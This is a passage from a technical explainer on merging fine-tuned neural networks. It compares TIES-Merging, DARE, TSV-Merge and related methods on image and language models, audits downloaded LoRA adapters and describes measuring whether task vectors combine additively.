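| Task arithmetic, tuned | 70.1 | 84.5 | 73.2 | 73.3 | 63.9 |
| TIES, tuned | 73.6 | 86.0 | 73.9 | 76.9 | 66.4 |

The dashes mark where the default settings could not be tested fairly, because Yadav and colleagues chose those settings using the (IA)³ models. On these models, RegMean scores the same as simple averaging on every task, probably because RegMean applies to weight matrices and (IA)³ doesn't train any.

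With tuning, TIES scored 0.7 to 3.6 points higher than task arithmetic in all five settings. These gains closed 7% to 27% of the gap between task arithmetic and joint training.

Without tuning, TIES-Merging's advantage over task arithmetic on ViT-B/32 was 12 points, mostly because a coefficient of 0.4 is too large for eight task vectors in this model. At 0.4, task arithmetic scored 36.7% on the everyday scenes of SUN397, far below unmodified CLIP's 63.2%. Tuning the coefficient raised task arithmetic's average from 60.4% to 70.1% and removed most of the difference.

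TIES is less sensitive to the coefficient because it averages the task vectors instead of adding them, so the merged vector doesn't keep growing as more tasks are merged. With T5-large, the best coefficient for task arithmetic fell from 0.9–1.0 for two tasks to 0.5 for seven. For TIES, it was mostly between 1.5 and 2 regardless of the number of tasks. Across the coefficients tried on T5 models, scores ranged from 68% to 75% for TIES and from 55% to 75% for task arithmetic.

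Without tuning, task arithmetic scored higher than TIES on T5-base, 73.2% to 69.7%. The paper's individual task scores for task arithmetic average 73.9%, which would make its lead slightly larger. TIES was 9 to 12 points behind on three of the seven tasks: answering science questions, choosing the ending of a story, and finding sentences that answer a question. Tuning raised TIES to 73.9%, so the default settings from the (IA)³ models did not suit T5-base.

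Interference still grew with the number of tasks. When Yadav and colleagues merged pairs of T5-large models, both TIES and task arithmetic had a normalized accuracy close to 100%. Both methods lost accuracy as more models were merged, but TIES lost it more slowly.

The merged T5 models were also tested on six tasks that no task vector covered. TIES averaged 35.3% with T5-base and 40.4% with T5-large, 1.0 and 4.4 points ahead of RegMean, the next-best method. This is weak evidence of better generalization because the scores are low. Several of the models scored well below the 50% that guessing would give on two-choice tasks.

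A merged model can also be a starting point for fine-tuning. Yadav and colleagues merged BERT models for seven language tasks and fine-tuned the result on an eighth. Starting from a TIES merge gave 80.1% on RTE, a small test of logical entailment, compared with 78.3% from a task-arithmetic merge and 66.4% from the original BERT. On WNLI, which tests pronoun resolution, the TIES merge was a slightly worse starting point than the original model.

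### The contribution of each step

Yadav and colleagues also removed one step of TIES at a time and measured average scores on held-out data:

| Version | T5-base | (IA)³ |
|---|---|---|
| Full TIES | 74.5 | 70.7 |
| Without trimming | 73.0 | 70.6 |
| Without electing signs | 73.1 | 69.6 |
| Without the disjoint mean | 72.6 | 67.5 |
| Without scaling (λ = 1) | 72.0 | 65.5 |

Tuning the scaling coefficient made the largest difference for both models, followed by using the disjoint mean. Without the disjoint mean, the average includes the zeros left by trimming, so a change that only one task needs becomes small again. Trimming made almost no difference for the (IA)³ models.

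Electing signs, the step that resolves conflicts, added 1.4 points for T5-base and 1.1 for (IA)³. In these tests, sign conflicts mattered less than the size of the merged changes did.

### Signs from joint training

The majority vote may often choose the wrong sign. To measure how much these mistakes lower the merged model's score, Yadav and colleagues trained one (IA)³ model jointly on all eleven tasks and used the signs of its weight changes in place of the elected ones. The sizes of the changes still came from the single-task models. This "oracle" merge scored 72.0%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary TIES and 73.1% for joint training.

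Given the right signs, the single-task vectors are nearly enough for a good merge. But the experiment isn't a practical method, because anyone who has the jointly trained model doesn't need to merge.

If the weight changes from joint training follow a normal distribution, the oracle signs also specify most of their direction, because replacing each change with its sign alone gives a vector with a cosine similarity of about 0.80 to the original. Without a control that combines the same signs with changes of equal or random size, we cannot tell how much of the 72.0% comes from the merged models.

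Estimating the signs from little data helped much less. Yadav and colleagues trained a joint model on 32 examples per task, starting from the average of the single-task models. Using this model's signs raised the TIES score from 66.4% to 67.7%. When the joint training started from scratch with the same number of examples, the score was 66.5%.

### Sign conflicts between models for the same task

Yadav and colleagues found that sign conflicts were about as common between models fine-tuned for the same task as between models for different tasks. They checked this for three tasks, using ten BERT models per task that other people had fine-tuned. A sign conflict therefore does not necessarily mean that two tasks need opposite changes. They attribute the conflicts within a task to large networks having many ways to solve it, so separate training runs can change the same weight in opposite directions.

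Both kinds of merge showed more conflicts as the number of models increased, but this would happen even with random signs, because the measure counts a weight as conflicting if any two models disagree on its sign. With ten models and independent random signs, a weight has a 99.8% chance of conflicting. The highest rate among the BERT models was almost 80%, so it is not evidence of more conflict than chance would produce.

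Merging the ten models for each task also gave little reason to resolve their conflicts:

| Method | RTE | MRPC | WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 59.9 | 78.2 | 56.3 |
| Task arithmetic | 71.8 | 86.0 | 59.2 |
| TIES | 72.2 | 86.8 | 58.8 |

TIES and task arithmetic were within a point of each other on all three tasks.

Later measurements suggest that the rate of sign conflicts mostly reflects the angle between two task vectors. If the values of two vectors follow a normal distribution and their cosine similarity is c, the expected share of weights with matching signs is

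1/2 + arcsin(c)/π

In *Altair-Nidhogg*, Khan, R and P (2026) checked this formula on specialist versions of a text classifier with 421 million weights, each fine-tuned with some extra data for one skill, such as resisting instructions hidden in the text. They computed each task vector by subtracting the weights of the same ordinary fine-tuned model from those of a specialist. Pairs of task vectors agreed in sign on 66.5% of the weights that both had changed, compared with the 65.0% predicted by the formula.

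Much of this agreement comes from subtracting the same model from each specialist, rather than from cooperation between the skills. The random variation in that model's training enters every task vector with the same sign. When Khan and colleagues subtracted a shared model from two ordinary training runs, the resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.50, although neither run had a specialty.

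They also compared vectors for the same skill from different random seeds, using a separate ordinary model for each seed. They estimated that the skill accounted for only about 3% of a vector's squared length and random variation for the rest. If so, the sign of a typical change is weak evidence of what the task requires.

McClendon (2026), in *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, compared two LoRA adapters for an 8-billion-weight language model, one trained on easy tasks in a simulated set of phone apps and the other on harder ones. Their task vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.06 to 0.10 and agreed in sign on 51.9% of the weights that both had changed, close to the 50% expected by chance. The formula gives the same percentage for a cosine of 0.06.

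With only two models, the larger change always decides the sign vote, so TIES discards the smaller change wherever the signs conflict. McClendon describes this as an arbitrary choice between two nearly orthogonal directions.

Training can increase or reduce the number of sign conflicts. *PACT* (2026) trained separate LoRA adapters for different diagnostic strategies and trimmed half of each task vector. As training went on, the share of remaining weights with a conflict rose from 19.8% to 38.0%, while the average cosine similarity fell from 0.61 to 0.18. Periodically realigning the adapters cut conflicts to 0.38% but also raised the cosine similarity to about 1.0, which means the adapters' changes pointed in almost the same direction and TIES had very few conflicts to resolve.

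### DARE

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", removes changes at random instead of by size. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each change δ to zero with probability p and divide the remaining changes by 1 − p. The expected value of each change stays the same:

p × 0 + (1 − p) × δ/(1 − p) = δ

With p = 0.9, a change of 0.001 becomes zero nine times out of ten and 0.01 the rest of the time, so its average is still 0.001. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results, so its expected output also stays the same.

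The actual model uses only one random draw, which can differ from the average. The variance of each change is δ²p/(1 − p), so at p = 0.9 the typical error is three times the change. DARE can still work because a layer adds many such terms and their errors partly cancel. If 10,000 terms contribute equally, the typical error in their sum is 3%. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) uses a similar argument to explain why DARE barely changes the loss.

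In tests on fine-tuned language models, Yu and colleagues removed 90% of the weight changes with little loss of performance. A mathematics model with 70 billion weights still worked with 99% removed, but the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions did not. Rescaling the remaining changes was essential. With 90% removed, the 7-billion-weight model's intermediate results had a cosine similarity to the originals of above 0.95 with rescaling and about 0.68 without it.

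DARE works only if the changes are small, as Crisostomi also stresses. Yu and colleagues tested this with a programming model built on Code Llama, which is Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens. The model's weights are usually within 0.0002 of Code Llama's but often more than 0.01 away from Llama 2's. When they measured the changes from Llama 2 instead of Code Llama, dropping 10% of them lowered the programming model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 63.4% to zero.

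The variance formula is consistent with this failure. Dropping 10% of changes of size 0.01 gives a typical error of about 0.0033 per weight, compared with 0.0006 for dropping 90% of changes of size 0.0002.

In most tests, DARE did better than keeping only the largest changes, especially when few changes remained. A random sample includes both large and small changes, while trimming by size loses the combined effect of the small ones. Rescaling doesn't fix this, because the largest changes are already at full strength. With 70% of the changes trimmed by size, rescaling the rest lowered a 7-billion-weight model's mathematics score from 46.7% to 0.4%.

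A model can often work with only the largest fifth of its changes or with a random tenth, so many different subsets are enough. The discarded changes can therefore be "redundant" even if they had an effect.

Developers can apply DARE to each task vector before merging with another method. Yu and colleagues did this for three 13-billion-weight models based on Llama 2, fine-tuned for following instructions, mathematics and programming:

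| Method | Instructions (AlpacaEval) | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 67.2 | 64.2 | 36.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 69.0 | 58.5 | 18.3 |
| Task arithmetic with DARE | 69.3 | 56.5 | 23.2 |
| TIES | 65.9 | 62.6 | 22.0 |
| TIES with DARE | 72.5 | 58.0 | 29.3 |

DARE improved programming and instruction following but made mathematics worse. With task arithmetic, the programming gain was only eight of the test's 164 problems. On smaller BERT-style models, DARE raised average scores by 0.36% with task arithmetic and 0.84% with TIES.

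In one case, merging only the instruction and programming models using TIES without DARE produced a model that scored zero on both programming tests, although each original model could write programs on its own. Adding DARE raised the HumanEval score to 18.3%.

There is a theoretical reason to expect little benefit from combining DARE with task arithmetic. DARE preserves the expected value of every change, and therefore the expected sum of the task vectors, including any conflicts between them. For a linear layer, DARE adds noise without removing interference on average.

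DARE can have a larger effect on TIES by leaving fewer conflicts to resolve. If DARE removes 90% of the changes from each of three models, about nine in ten of the weights that still change are changed by only one model. TIES then keeps most of the remaining changes at their rescaled size, which makes the result more like a plain sum.

Khan and colleagues found no benefit from applying DARE to a sum of four full task vectors. The plain sum lowered general accuracy by 9.0 points, and the best DARE setting was another 0.4 points worse. TIES avoided this loss and kept 64% of the specialists' gains, compared with 42% for the plain sum and 52% for the average. Joint training kept more than 100%. The choice of method may matter less in much larger models. Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) found in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* that averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and TIES with DARE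 performed very similarly at the larger sizes they tested, up to 64 billion weights.

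## Later merging methods and their results on large language models

TIES-Merging and DARE treat a task vector as one long list of numbers and keep or drop each number separately. But most of a network's weights belong to matrices, and each matrix acts on a layer's inputs as a whole, so several later methods merge the weight changes matrix by matrix. These methods greatly improved merging for image models, but tests on language models have been much less encouraging.

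### What a flat list of weights leaves out

A layer's weight matrix W turns a list of inputs x into a list of outputs Wx. Fine-tuning changes the matrix by Δ, the layer's part of the task vector, and so adds Δx to the outputs.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. Fine-tuning on task A adds each input to the output in the same position, which changes the two weights on the weight matrix's diagonal. Fine-tuning on task B adds each input to the other output, which changes the two weights off the diagonal.

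| Input | A adds | B adds | The merged update adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The tasks change different weights, so their task vectors have a cosine similarity of zero and TIES finds no sign conflicts. But the merged update doubles the change on the first input and cancels it on the second.

A singular value decomposition (SVD) makes such overlaps visible. It writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

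Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v and an output direction u, called singular vectors, and a strength σ, called a singular value. For an input x, it computes how far x extends along v, multiplies the result by σ, and adds that much of u to the output. Within one matrix, the input directions are mutually orthogonal, and so are the output directions. The strongest piece comes first. A LoRA adapter of rank 4 has at most four pieces per matrix, while a full update to a matrix 768 numbers wide can have 768.

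### Task Singular Vectors

Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2024), in *Task Singular Vectors*, applied this decomposition to fully fine-tuned CLIP models and found that a few pieces preserve most of the accuracy. For ViT-B/32 on 20 image tasks, keeping only the strongest 3% of the pieces in each matrix lowered the single-task models' average accuracy by 1.5 points.

They also defined a measure of overlap between tasks. Let U contain the output directions of all tasks side by side, V their input directions, and Σ their singular values. The interference score for a layer is

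‖(UᵀU − I)Σ(VᵀV − I)‖₁

where I is the identity matrix and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of all entries. The score is zero if every task's directions are orthogonal to every other task's.

With two tasks, the score is the total size of the entries in two smaller matrices, U_AᵀΔ_BV_A and U_BᵀΔ_AV_B. The first gives the effect of B's update on A's input directions, measured along A's output directions, and the second does the same with the tasks exchanged. This measures interference more directly than the cosine similarity between the flattened updates. It leaves out changes that B's update makes to the outputs for A's inputs along directions A does not use, although the next layer receives those changes too.

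The merging method, TSV-Merge, works on one layer at a time:

1. Decompose each task's update with an SVD.
2. Keep the strongest 1/T of the pieces from each of the T tasks.
3. Put the remaining output directions of all tasks into one matrix and the input directions into another.
4. Replace each matrix with the closest one whose directions are all orthogonal.
5. Recombine the new directions with the original singular values, multiply by a scaling coefficient, and add the result to the starting weights.

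The method applies plain task arithmetic to the parts of the network that are not matrices. It needs data only to tune the coefficient, and Gargiulo and colleagues found that a coefficient of 1 was the best value or close to it in their tests.

The fourth step makes overlapping directions orthogonal while changing them as little as possible. Suppose task A's output direction is (1, 0) and task B's is (0.6, 0.8). The closest orthogonal pair is roughly (0.95, −0.32) and (0.32, 0.95), which turns each direction by 18 degrees. Gram-Schmidt, a simpler procedure, keeps the first direction fixed, so its result depends on the order of the tasks. If A came first, it would turn only B's direction, by 37 degrees.

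### Results on image models

Gargiulo and colleagues tested TSV-Merge on the eight image tasks from earlier sections and on larger sets of 14 and 20 tasks. Average accuracies were:

| Model and number of tasks | Unmodified CLIP | Task arithmetic | TSV-Merge | Single-task models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, 8 tasks | 48.3% | 70.8% | 85.9% | 92.8% |
| ViT-B/32, 20 tasks | 56.1% | 60.5% | 77.1% | 91.4% |
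| ViT-L/14, 8 tasks | 64.7% | 84.9% | 93.0% | 95.8% |
| ViT-L/14, 20 tasks | 65.2% | 74.0% | 87.7% | 94.7% |

TSV-Merge improved on task arithmetic by much more than TIES did. On 20 tasks with ViT-B/32, task arithmetic kept 13% of the improvement from fine-tuning, and TSV-Merge kept 59%. On eight tasks with ViT-L/14, the TSV-Merge model was within three points of eight separate models.

Neither main step explains the gain alone. With ViT-B/32, normalized accuracy was:

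| Version | 8 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 76.5% | 66.8% |
| Keeping only the strongest pieces | 75.2% | 66.3% |
| Making all directions orthogonal | 82.6% | 69.9% |
| Both | 92.3% | 84.3% |

The two steps depend on each other because a layer can hold only as many orthogonal directions as it has dimensions. With 768 dimensions, eight full updates bring 6,144 directions, so trying to make them all orthogonal distorts them badly. If each task keeps an eighth of its pieces, the total is exactly 768. Gargiulo and colleagues also proved that, with more than four tasks and few enough pieces per task, orthogonalizing the shortened sets causes no more total distortion than orthogonalizing the full ones.

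In a related experiment, the system knew which task each input belonged to and applied only that task's shortened update. For 20 tasks with ViT-B/32, this gave 90.6% accuracy, compared with 91.4% for the full single-task models and 77.1% for the merge. Discarding 95% of each update's pieces therefore lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, and combining the remaining pieces lowered it by another 13.5.

TSV-Merge cannot remove all interference because it does not use the tasks' inputs. It makes task B's input directions orthogonal to task A's, but the images in task A may still have components along both sets. Making shared directions orthogonal could even do harm if the fine-tuned models had learned something useful to both tasks. The interference score was highest in the early layers and fell with depth, which matches the pattern Tang and colleagues found when removing classes from image classifiers.

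### Other ways to reduce overlap

Two other methods change only the strengths of the directions in a merged update, which are given by its singular values. Iso-C sums the task vectors in each layer, decomposes the sum and replaces all the singular values with their mean. Strengths of 8, 3 and 1 would all become 4, so a few strong directions can no longer dominate. Subspace Boosting raises only the weakest values, up to a chosen cutoff. Both methods depend on the weak directions containing useful information. If those directions are mostly noise from training, strengthening them makes the model worse.

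Developers can also reduce overlap before merging by changing how they fine-tune. Linearized fine-tuning does this but requires extra computation. For LoRA adapters, *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) describes LoRI, which freezes random projection matrices and uses a sparsity mask for each task to limit which weights training can change. Another method, OSRM, keeps adapters in orthogonal subspaces.

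Two tasks whose masks do not overlap cannot have sign conflicts, but they can still interfere. In the two-input example, the tasks changed different weights and still cancelled each other. The main practical drawback of these methods is that someone has to plan for the merge before training, so they cannot help a user who wants to combine models that other people have already fine-tuned.

### Twelve downloaded checkpoints per language model

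*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) is the broadest comparison on language models. For each of two Llama and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights, the researchers downloaded twelve publicly available fine-tuned versions. They merged random subsets of two to ten versions, and then all twelve, using task arithmetic, TIES, TSV-Merge, Iso-C, Subspace Boosting and Model Stock. Model Stock averages the models and moves the result back toward the starting weights, moving it further when the task vectors differ more in direction.

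The researchers averaged accuracy over sixteen standard benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and medicine. The table shows the change from the starting model, in points, averaged across the four models. Subspace Boosting appears twice because it works on top of another method.

| Method | 2 merged | 4 merged | 8 merged | 12 merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.50 | +0.87 | +1.02 |
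| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.13 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.14 | +0.17 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −1.75 | −2.00 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.23 | −2.70 | −5.36 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −2.55 | +0.43 | +1.07 |
| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.06 | +0.22 | +0.32 | +0.36 |

Hitit and colleagues conclude that only task arithmetic reliably improves on the starting model, and that the other methods typically bring no notable improvement. Every task-arithmetic merge they tried with six or more checkpoints beat the starting model. The larger merges provide less varied evidence, because any two subsets of ten chosen from the twelve checkpoints share at least eight. The gain was also small, at about one point. Adding Subspace Boosting gave about the same gain with twelve checkpoints but did badly with two or four.

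The study's "task arithmetic" averaged the task vectors, because its merging software divided their sum by their number. In a merge of twelve, each task vector therefore had a coefficient of 1/12. This is the uniform soup from the first section. When the researchers turned off the division, accuracy fell quickly as they raised the coefficient.

The strength of the update matters just as much for the other methods. *A Systematic Study of Model Merging Techniques in Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reported that TIES lost 4.3 points with twelve checkpoints. The 2026 version sets the coefficient for TIES to 0.1, because accuracy fell steadily at higher values, and reports a gain of 0.1 points.

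TSV-Merge and Iso-C kept a coefficient of 1, and the published coefficient tests cover only task arithmetic and TIES. The merged models from TSV-Merge and Iso-C were much farther from the starting weights than those from task arithmetic. Iso-C replaces singular values with their mean, which never makes an update longer, so it must have started from an update longer than the average of the task vectors, most likely their sum. For twelve orthogonal task vectors of equal length, the average is 0.29 times as long as one vector, and the sum is 3.5 times as long.

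The comparison is therefore partly between small and large updates. A lower coefficient would probably bring TSV-Merge and Iso-C closer to the starting model's accuracy, as it did for TIES. It is unknown whether either could then beat plain averaging.

Hitit and colleagues also report that task arithmetic beat the best single checkpoint for three of the four models, but their table does not support this claim well. In it, 17% to 75% of the individual checkpoints score higher than the one listed as best, so that checkpoint cannot be the best of the twelve. For the 8-billion-weight Llama model, the listed checkpoint scored 59.0%, and no merge of four or more checkpoints reached that score.

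### Why averaging gave a small gain

On average, a single downloaded checkpoint scored 1.11 points below its starting model, while the merge of twelve scored 1.02 points above it. Hitit and colleagues call this constructive interference. But a simple calculation that assumes no interaction between the task vectors gives nearly the same results, so the checkpoints may not complement each other in the way the term suggests.

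Suppose a typical task vector has a first-order effect of G points on average accuracy and a second-order cost of c points. A merge of n checkpoints multiplies each task vector by 1/n. The n first-order effects then add up to G. Each second-order cost shrinks to c/n², and there are n of them. The total change is

G − c/n

The results for one and twelve checkpoints give G = 1.21 and c = 2.32. The formula then predicts the sizes in between:

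| Checkpoints merged | Predicted change | Measured change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| 4 | +0.63 | +0.50 |
| 6 | +0.83 | +0.74 |
| 8 | +0.92 | +0.87 |
| 10 | +0.98 | +0.93 |

The predictions are all within 0.13 points of the measurements. Under this account, fine-tuning moves the weights in a slightly useful direction but goes too far, and averaging keeps the useful part while reducing the damage. Shrinking a single task vector would not work as well, because it would also shrink the useful part. The same formula gives a best coefficient of about 0.26 for one typical checkpoint, with a gain of only 0.16 points.

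The good fit does not establish the cause, because averaging would reduce the effect of any random variation in each checkpoint's weight change by the same factor of 1/n. Whatever the cause, the small gain is weak evidence that the merged models combine distinct skills.

Hitit and colleagues suggest that the more elaborate methods did poorly because the checkpoints' updates conflict, but their measurements give little sign that the updates directly oppose each other. Most pairs of task vectors had a cosine similarity very close to zero, and no pair was below −0.003. Individual layers had both positive and negative values, so the overall figure may hide conflicts. A cosine similarity near zero also does not rule out interference.

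### An audit of downloaded adapters

Public collections also contain adapters that don't suit the model a user wants to change. Aharon and colleagues checked candidate LoRA adapters for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model by comparing the base model named in each adapter's settings file with the model they wanted to use, and by measuring the length of each adapter's weight change.

Two adapters failed. One, listed as a programming adapter, had a weight change with a total length of 0.02 and hardly changed the model's outputs. The other, whose weight change had a length of 46, was trained on Llama 3, although its web page described it as compatible with Llama 3.1.

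Four adapters passed, one each for mathematics, programming, general language tasks and medicine. Aharon and colleagues merged them and tested the result on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), HumanEval (programming) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics).

| Model | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70.7% | 62.8% | 15.4% |
| Plain sum | 60.3% | 44.5% | 14.2% |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | 70.5% | 56.1% | 17.0% |
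| TIES | 71.2% | 54.3% | 17.2% |
| DARE | 62.2% | 45.7% | 14.4% |

Adding the adapters one after another at full strength, which gives the same result as summing them, lowered scores by 10.5 points on GSM8K and 18.3 on HumanEval. DARE did little better on either test, which is unsurprising for a method that preserves the expected sum. TIES and task arithmetic with a coefficient of 0.5 both stayed at the starting model's level on GSM8K.

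Keeping that level is a modest achievement, because a merge with a coefficient of zero would do the same. None of the four adapters clearly improved GSM8K on its own, so the test measures how well a merge avoids damage and provides little evidence of whether it combines skills. The gains on MATH-500 are within the margin of error.

Most of the 10.5-point loss on GSM8K appears to come from adapters that lower the score on their own, and there is no sign that combining them lowered it further. The mathematics adapter alone lowered the score by 4.7 points and the general language adapter by 5.3, while the medical adapter raised it by 1.6. The programming adapter alone scored 2.2 points below the starting model in a later run. These effects sum to −10.6 points, almost exactly the measured loss, though the agreement is partly luck because each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

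On Mistral 7B, the mathematics adapter raised the score by 2.9 points and the general language adapter lowered it by 13.3. Adding these effects predicts a loss of 10.4 points, but the merged model lost only 5.1, so the near-perfect sum on Llama is not a general rule.

The separate scores also show that an update's length can be a poor guide to its effect. The mathematics adapter had a length of 16.6 and the general language adapter only 1.1, yet both lowered the GSM8K score by about the same amount. If the four Llama adapters are roughly orthogonal, the mathematics adapter accounts for about 98% of the squared length of their sum.

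### The effect of one unsuitable adapter

Aharon and colleagues then measured how the two rejected adapters would have changed their results. They repeated the plain sum with newer test software, which gave slightly different scores:

| Adapters in the plain sum | GSM8K | Change from the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| The four that passed | 61.5% | −9.2 |
| The four plus the near-zero adapter | 61.2% | −9.6 |
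| The four plus the Llama 3 adapter | 38.1% | −32.7 |
| Both rejected adapters in place of programming and medicine | 49.1% | −21.7 |

The last row shows the set they had first planned to merge. Without the checks, they would have reported more than twice the damage and could have blamed the merging method. Nearly all of the difference comes from the Llama 3 adapter.

Aharon and colleagues attribute the adapter's effect to the mismatch between base models. Their experiment does not isolate that cause, because they did not test the adapter on Llama 3. The adapter also has by far the largest weight change of any of the Llama adapters, and what it learned may reduce mathematical ability on any model. Any of these causes would be a reason to test each adapter separately before merging it.

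Unsuitable adapters are easy to download by accident. Aharon and colleagues drew 80 adapters at random from search results for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3, and only six passed both checks. Many of the others were probably fine for the model they were trained on, such as an earlier version of Mistral, but a user who relied on the search results would have applied them to the wrong model.

A more careful merging method made little difference compared with these checks. The researchers tried a procedure, inspired by OSRM, that removes from each new adapter any output directions that earlier adapters already use. For the four suitable adapters, it scored 63.5% on GSM8K, against 61.5% for the plain sum, a gain too small to distinguish from noise. It made no difference on HumanEval.

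They also searched for a separate coefficient for each adapter, including negative ones, and found that subtracting half of the mathematics adapter worked best on 200 GSM8K training problems. On the full test, this combination scored 67.2%, below both task arithmetic and TIES. The search was unreliable, as its results list what should be the same combination three times, with scores of 49.0%, 47.0% and 34.0%.

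### Reconciling the image and language results

Gargiulo and colleagues tested each merged image model on the tasks its components had learned, while Hitit and colleagues tested merged language models on a fixed set of sixteen general-ability benchmarks, whatever each checkpoint had learned. The language checkpoints include models named Home-Llama and Shark-Tank-Offer-Evaluator, as well as one adapted to Italian. A merged model could fully retain what one of these checkpoints had learned without scoring higher on any of the benchmarks.

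Fine-tuning also helped much more in the image tests. It raised ViT-B/32 from 48.3% to 92.8% on the eight tasks, so a merge that kept most of the weight changes' effect would do well. In the language tests, fine-tuning lowered the average checkpoint's benchmark scores, so a method designed to keep more of the weight change, such as TSV-Merge, preserves the harm as well as any gains. Methods that stay close to the starting model have an advantage in such a test, even if they would lose more of a skill that fine-tuning had taught.

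The image experiments were also more controlled. The same researchers usually fine-tuned all the models in a similar way, and the merged model received the right list of class names for each task. The downloaded language models came from many developers who used different training methods, and their weight changes varied in size, so a coefficient that suits one model may be far too large for another.

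The differences between methods may shrink in larger models, as they did when Yadav, Vu and colleagues tested Google's proprietary PaLM models with up to 64 billion weights. Hitit and colleagues used open models with at most 8 billion weights. The earlier PaLM study did not include TSV-Merge or Iso-C, so its results don't show whether those two methods' problems would disappear in larger models.

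A smaller experiment by Hitit and colleagues is more like the image tests. For each of the two Qwen3 models, they chose three checkpoints trained for mathematics and three for medicine, and tested the merges on questions from those fields. With the 8-billion-weight model, merging all six gave nearly the same scores as merging only the three for the field in question, whichever method they used. With the 4-billion-weight model, the scores were also nearly the same for task arithmetic and TIES, but they differed more for Iso-C and for task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting.

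Hitit and colleagues take this as evidence that the mixed collection of checkpoints caused the poor results in their main test. It does suggest that adding medical models to a mathematical merge does little harm. But averaging six models instead of three also halves each model's coefficient, and the scores barely changed. That could mean that the skills survive when the weight changes are halved, or that the specialists had added little to the starting model. Researchers could separate these explanations by using specialists with large measured gains on their own tasks and tuning the coefficient for every method.

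## Measuring whether two weight differences combine additively

Benchmark scores can show whether a merged model still works, but they are a poor test of whether the effects of its task vectors add. They reflect only how many answers are right, not how close the model came to giving different ones. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a right answer from 55% to 95%, and merging lowers it to 60%. If the model always gives its most likely answer, it answers correctly in all three cases, even though merging has undone most of the increase.

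A bad score does not prove that the weight differences interact, either. In the audit of downloaded Llama adapters, the plain sum scored poorly on GSM8K even though the adapters' effects on that score were close to additive.

### The four-model comparison

Measuring an interaction takes four models: the base (the starting model), the base plus task vector a, the base plus task vector b, and the base plus both. Let f be any output or score, measured in the same way on all four. If the effects add, then

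f(both) = f(a) + f(b) − f(base)

The base is subtracted once because each single-vector model already includes it. The interaction is whatever this prediction misses:

f(both) − f(a) − f(b) + f(base)

The two-weight model from the first section gives 9x − 3x − 6x + 2x = 2x, the extra output found there.

Normalized accuracy leaves out part of this comparison because it doesn't include the score of b's model on task a. If the merged model does worse on task a, b alone may have lowered the score, without any interaction between the two weight differences.

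### The choice of scale

Whether two effects add also depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose a word has a probability of 50% in the base model and 80% after either update alone. Adding the two increases of 30 points predicts 110%, which is impossible. In terms of odds, the word starts at 1 to 1 and each update multiplies this by 4, so both together should give 16 to 1, or 94.1%. Multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds.

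The choice of scale can reverse the sign of the interaction. If each update alone raises a probability from 10% to 20%, adding the changes in probability predicts 30% for the merged model, while adding the changes in log-odds predicts 36%. A measured value of 33% would then be a positive interaction on the probability scale and a negative one on the log-odds scale.

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, used logits, the scores from which a language model computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word). They added the logits of the two single-vector models, subtracted those of the base, and converted the result to probabilities. For each token v, this gives

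p_add(v) ∝ p_a(v) × p_b(v) ÷ p_base(v)

In the example, the word gets 0.8 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.28, and all other words together get 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.08. The word's share of the total is again 94.1%.

Any set of logits converts to valid probabilities, and logits suit the linear explanation of task arithmetic. If a network's logits respond linearly to its weights, the interaction measured in logits is exactly zero. Measuring the same network in probabilities would show an interaction caused only by the conversion from logits. Still, Zhu and colleagues describe their scale as a choice, and two task vectors that combine additively in logits may not do so in accuracy.

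### The interaction ratio

The method has five steps:

1. Build the models θ₀ + αa + βb for every α and β from 0 to 1.2 in steps of 0.2. Of these 49 combinations, 36 contain both vectors.
2. For each of the 36, predict the next-token probabilities from the logits of the base, the model with αa alone and the model with βb alone.
3. Measure the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities. This compares each distribution with the average of the two. It is 0 if they are identical and about 0.69 if they have no tokens in common.
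4. Measure the same divergence between the merged model and the base.
5. Average both divergences over all prompts and all 36 models, then divide the first average by the second.

The result is the interaction ratio, usually given as a percentage. If the word in the example had a probability of 90% in the merged model instead of the predicted 94.1%, the first divergence would be 0.0029 and the second 0.102, for a ratio of 2.9%. A divergence is never negative, so the ratio measures the size of the interaction but not whether it makes the merged model better or worse than predicted.

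Using the single-vector models in the prediction separates the interaction between the vectors from curvature along each one. For example, the function w₁² + w₂² outputs 2 at the weights (1, 1) and 5 after raising either weight by 1. The four-model prediction is 5 + 5 − 2 = 8, which is exactly the output after raising both. Extrapolating from the slopes at the starting weights would predict only 6, and someone could mistake the curvature for an interaction. In the second-order expansion from the section on why adding weights can work, the comparison cancels each vector's own term and leaves the term that involves both.

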